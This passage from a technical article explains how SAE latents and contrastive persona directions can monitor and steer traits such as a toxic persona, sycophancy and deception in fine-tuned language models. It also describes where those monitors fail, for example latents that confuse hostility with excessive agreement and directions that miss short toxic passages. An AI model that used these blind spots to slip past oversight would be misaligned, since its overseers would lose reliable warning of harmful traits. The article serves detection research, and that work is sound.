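The same latent, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing call "provocative", ranked first in both studies. Among the top 100 latents in each study, it also had the strongest steering effect, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. It was most active on long, heated political arguments, and its direction promoted words such as "outrage", "unacceptable" and "revolt". GPT-5 described the steered answers as provocative, aggressive and incendiary.

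Surprisingly, one latent controls both hostility and excessive agreement. It may represent an extreme tone, which can make an attack harsher or an endorsement more emphatic. Selecting a latent with labeled pairs for a trait doesn't guarantee that the latent is specific to that trait. A developer who used this one to monitor for excessive agreement could get the same high reading from a model that had become malicious.

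#### Latents for the Big Five

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, chose latents for the Big Five personality dimensions in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They had a language model write pairs of sentences with the same situation and syntax but opposite behavior, such as an outgoing and a reserved reaction to the same event. They ran the sentences through an SAE and took each latent's highest strength in each sentence. A latent's score was

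Δ*f* = |*P*(active on positive sentences) − *P*(active on negative sentences)|

If a latent is active on 45 of 50 outgoing sentences and 5 of 50 reserved ones, its score is |0.9 − 0.1| = 0.8. A latent for the situation itself should be active about equally often in both sets and score near zero.

The researchers found that a high score didn't ensure a strong effect on the model's output, so they also tested the candidate latents by steering the model with them. They varied the steering strength from −5 to 5 and kept only the latents that moved the answers steadily from one pole to the other. A large Qwen model judged the answers, and people checked its judgments.

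They then compared one latent per trait with contrastive activation addition on a personality questionnaire. In most cases, the latents could push the model toward either pole and left almost all its answers valid. The contrastive directions worked well for agreeableness and openness, but for extraversion and conscientiousness they could strengthen only one pole and left the model unable to answer about 20% of the questions. With the neuroticism direction, the model produced almost nothing meaningful.

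This comparison probably favors the latents. Zhang and colleagues used their own tests to choose the latents and a suitable steering strength for them, but took the strength for the contrastive directions from earlier work on other models. If a steered model stops making sense, the strength was probably too high, and a lower strength along the same direction might have worked.

Their test of social skills is more informative about what the latents mean. Steering toward extraversion improved teamwork but worsened attention to detail, while steering toward openness improved creativity but worsened the handling of responsibilities. Psychologists have reported similar trade-offs in people. The model may have learned these trade-offs from how writers portray such people, but the results still suggest that each latent affects a whole pattern of behavior and not just a few characteristic words.

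In *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, Courtis and Hu (2026) used several latents per trait in the same model. They prompted it to write 12,000 social media updates with varying levels of each trait, compared high-scoring updates with low-scoring ones, and looked for latents that enhanced or suppressed the trait. They then searched for the best number and strength of each kind. Extraversion needed 13 latents in total, while openness needed 25 enhancing latents alone.

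To evaluate the result, language models and people compared a steered text with an unsteered one and chose which showed more of the trait. A classification counted as correct only if the judge picked the steered text more than 80% of the time.

| Trait | Correct: language models | Correct: people |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 94% | 98% |
| Neuroticism | 92% | 95% |
| Agreeableness | 78% | 58% |
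| Extraversion | 74% | 65% |
| Openness | 50% | 30% |

Openness may have done badly because chatbots already come across as curious and imaginative, which leaves little for steering to add.

Courtis and Hu averaged the activations on each side before encoding them, which can hide a latent that is active on only a few answers. Suppose a latent has to score above 1 to be active, and it scores 5 on one positive answer and 0 on the other nine. Encoding each answer and then averaging gives a strength of 0.5. Encoding the average activation gives a score of 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the latent's strength is zero.

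In *Facet-Level Persona Control by Trait-Activated Routing with Contrastive SAE for Role-Playing LLMs*, Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026) averaged the latents' strengths after encoding. They divided each Big Five dimension into six facets, such as assertiveness, and had a language model write 250 positive and 250 negative sentences for each facet, or 15,000 in all. They then subtracted each facet's average strengths on the negative sentences from those on the positive ones and kept only the most relevant latents. Further training moved the result closer to the positive examples and away from the negative ones. The finished vector combines many latents, so it is a contrastive direction built inside the dictionary.

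Two models, steered while playing 26 fictional characters, answered personality questions, some abstract and some set in a particular situation. The table shows how many characters were correct on all five dimensions, with and without a written description of the character's traits in the prompt.

| Model and questions | Plain contrastive | Dictionary-based | Plain contrastive + description | Dictionary-based + description |
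|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, abstract | 19 | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Qwen3-4B, in context | 20 | 20 | 21 | 23 |
| Mistral-7B, abstract | 20 | 19 | 10 | 22 |
| Mistral-7B, in context | 22 | 21 | 12 | 23 |

Without the description, the two methods never differed by more than one character. On Mistral, the dictionary-based vectors gave clearly more fluent answers. Only 3 to 7% had faults such as repetition or breaking character, compared with 26 to 29% for plain contrastive directions. The dictionary-based vectors also combined much better with the description there. But they had extra training, so these advantages may not come from the dictionary itself.

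All three personality studies measured the effects of steering. They give good reason to think that researchers can find latents that affect a trait by comparing contrasting examples, but they didn't test how accurately those latents measure the trait.

### From a flagged latent to a monitored score

A developer could use a dictionary to discover traits that nobody thought to name, and a contrastive direction to measure named traits repeatedly, since it tends to read them slightly more accurately. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar approach, an early-warning system that might combine model diffing with other techniques such as probes.

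The example below applies the idea to latent #10, using invented readings. It combines steps that researchers have tested in separate studies and adds two proposed steps that go beyond those studies: writing a trait description from a latent's examples, and checking that the latent and the new direction agree.

#### Flag the latent and train controls

A developer fine-tunes GPT-4o on 6,000 health answers without knowing that 300 of them are subtly wrong. The fine-tuned model scores 0% on the standard misalignment test, as did the model that Wang and colleagues trained on this mixture. The developer ranks the latents by how much their mean strength rose on the fine-tuning examples and finds latent #10 near the top, with an increase of 0.30.

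Such latents can also rise after training on good advice, so the developer needs to know how much of the rise is normal. They have a doctor check a set of health answers, then train three control models on those answers with different random seeds. The latent rises by 0.09, 0.10 and 0.11 in the controls. The original rise is about 0.20 larger than the controls' average, which is ten times the spread between them.

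Wang and colleagues tested both parts of this step. Latent #10 was among the top 100 when they ranked latents on the fine-tuning data, and its activation rose less in models trained on correct answers. Their controls were easy to make because they had generated a correct version of every answer, but a developer with real data may have to pay for correct versions.

#### Describe the trait and build a direction

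The developer next reads texts that activate the latent, including some that activate it only moderately as well as those that activate it most strongly. For latent #10, these include offensive speech in news reports, jailbreaks that set up an immoral character, and chats in which the assistant plays one. The developer has to decide what these texts have in common and which part of that matters in an assistant. One possible description is "answers as a contemptuous character who enjoys disregarding ethics and the law". Its opposite could be a respectful character who takes ethics and the law seriously.

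If a latent responds to many subjects, its description should name a manner, such as sarcasm, rather than a subject. Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated certain latents. The top documents for the villain latents came from a few topics, but for some sarcasm and jailbreak latents, no topic accounted for more than 10% of the top documents. A developer who read only a few of these might have mistaken a sarcasm latent for one about politics.

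The developer can then follow the usual procedure for a persona vector, with the original GPT-4o playing both characters. Because latent #10 seems to represent a whole character, the developer could also use several different characters on each side of the contrast. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) builds a deception direction this way, by subtracting the average vector of honest personas from that of deceptive ones.

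If GPT-4o refuses to play the toxic character, the developer could steer it with latent #10 to produce the positive answers, then record its activations on the finished text with the steering turned off. But the answers would come from the latent, so later agreement between the latent and the direction would be much weaker evidence.

#### Check the direction on new prompts

The developer sets aside some questions before building the direction and uses them to test it. The test should also include answers that are likely to cause confusion. Suppose that the average readings over the assistant's tokens are:

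| Answer | Latent #10's strength | Projection onto the new direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Contemptuous advice to break the law | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Summary of a murder trial | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Polite advice to break the law | 0.1 | 6.0 |

Both readouts separate contemptuous, illegal advice from ordinary advice. The latent also activates on the murder trial, where the bad character is someone other than the assistant. The direction does better on that case, but it gives a high reading to polite advice to break the law, so it seems to track illegality as well as contempt.

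Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants to detect. If they want to measure only the character, they could ask for illegal advice on both sides of the contrast and make only the positive character contemptuous, so that illegality largely cancels out. They could keep the direction and rename it if they want to catch any encouragement to break the law.

Next, the developer tests the direction by steering with it. Adding the direction to the original GPT-4o should produce the character in the description, and adding a random direction of the same length should not. Subtracting the direction from a misaligned model should make that model behave better. The fine-tuned model in this case has no visible misbehavior to remove, so the developer needs a different model for the subtraction test, such as one trained entirely on wrong health answers.

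It's worth testing both whether a latent can cause misalignment and whether it can reverse it, because one doesn't guarantee the other. The latents that were best at causing misalignment in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B failed to reverse it across all of Vetter and colleagues' training subjects. A different Gemma 2 latent reduced misalignment to about 1% in every subject.

#### Turn the projection into a score

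The developer now chooses 200 ordinary prompts and keeps them fixed. The original model's answers project to 3.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The controls average 3.1 and the suspect model 3.4. If the suspect and control answers vary equally and independently, the standard error of the difference between two such averages is

√(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1

The suspect model is therefore 0.3, or three standard errors, above an average control. A single reading that high would occur by chance about one time in 700, and the developer is checking only one direction instead of two million latents. They can repeat the measurement on each new version, and measure the finished reference answers again to check whether the readout itself has shifted.

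A rise still doesn't show what caused it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, trace behavior back to training data using a vector that can be either a persona vector or a latent's direction. One of the methods they cover compares the training answer *y* with the answer *y*′ that the model would have given to the same prompt *x*:

score = *v* · (*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y*′))

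A high score means training on the answer would move the model along *v*. If *v* has length 1, the training answer projects to 6, and the model's own answer projects to 3, the score is 3. If both project to 6, the score is zero, because the example would not move the model further toward the trait.

Kowal and colleagues show that this score approximates a slower calculation based on how each example changes the model's weights. They tested several methods on four datasets in which half the examples were benign. After they removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained, the models showed much less of the trait. The weight-based calculation worked best, but it took 1,170 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with 142 for the formula above and 57 for projecting the training answer alone. In the health case, the developer could score all 6,000 answers and have the doctor read the highest-scoring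 ones first.

### What disagreement between the readings can mean

A contrastive direction may have a low cosine similarity with each related dictionary latent even when both readouts work. If the dictionary divides a trait equally among 25 latents at right angles to each other, a contrastive direction that captures the whole trait has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with each of them. A low cosine similarity is therefore no reason to reject the direction, and comparing the two readouts on the same answers is more useful.

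If the latent's activation and the projection onto the contrastive direction diverge, projecting onto the latent's decoder direction can help locate the cause. This projection doesn't use the encoder or the sparsity rule, so it separates a problem with the dictionary from a difference in meaning between the latent and the contrastive direction.

| Latent's strength | Projection onto latent's direction | Contrastive projection | Likely explanation |
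|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Up | Up | A more specific latent has absorbed the concept, or the latent has fallen below the sparsity cutoff |
| Flat | Flat | Up | The description covers more than the latent, or the direction has picked up something else, such as tone |
| Up | Up | Flat | The latent is responding to quoted characters, the description missed part of its meaning, or two changes cancel along the contrastive direction |

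The next step depends on the explanation. If the latent is flat because of the sparsity rule, the developer can use the projection onto the latent's direction instead. If only the contrastive direction has risen, the developer can read the answers with the highest projections, which may show whether they have the trait or only share a style with answers that do. If only the latent has risen, the developer should first check whether it also rises in the controls.

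The two readouts can also mislead when they agree. If the direction, like the latent, responds to quoted villains, both would rise when the new training data contained many crime stories. They can also share a mistake because the developer wrote the description after reading the latent's examples. The only way to settle whether a joint rise reflects a change in the trait is to test the model's behavior on prompts that give the trait a chance to show.

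### What a direction loses when it replaces a latent

Turning a latent into a contrastive direction requires a short written description of the latent, and the direction may miss anything the description leaves out. For example, the texts that most activate the "provocative" latent are political arguments, so someone might describe it as political outrage and build a direction from angry and calm political answers. That direction might never respond to a model that had started to endorse its users' mistaken beliefs, although the latent had a strong effect on that behavior.

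The direction is also worse than the latent at singling out a short passage. Suppose that 10 tokens in a 500-token answer are toxic, and that each raises both the latent's activation and the projection onto the direction by 10. The average projection over the answer rises by only 10 × 10/500 = 0.2, which is hard to notice if the averages of ordinary answers vary by 1.0. The latent's peak still stands out because the latent is zero on nearly every other token. A developer could look for peaks in the projection too, but projections fluctuate on every token. If they follow a normal distribution, the highest of 500 independent projections is typically about three standard deviations above average even in a harmless answer.

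A single direction also lacks the context that other latents provide. In OpenAI's models, latent #10, the toxic persona latent, rose together with latents for sarcasm or understatement, and the combination gave some clue to what kind of bad data had caused the change. A developer who kept only a direction for the toxic persona would have to build others to recover that information. They would also stop looking for new traits, so they should search the dictionary again whenever the training data changes substantially.
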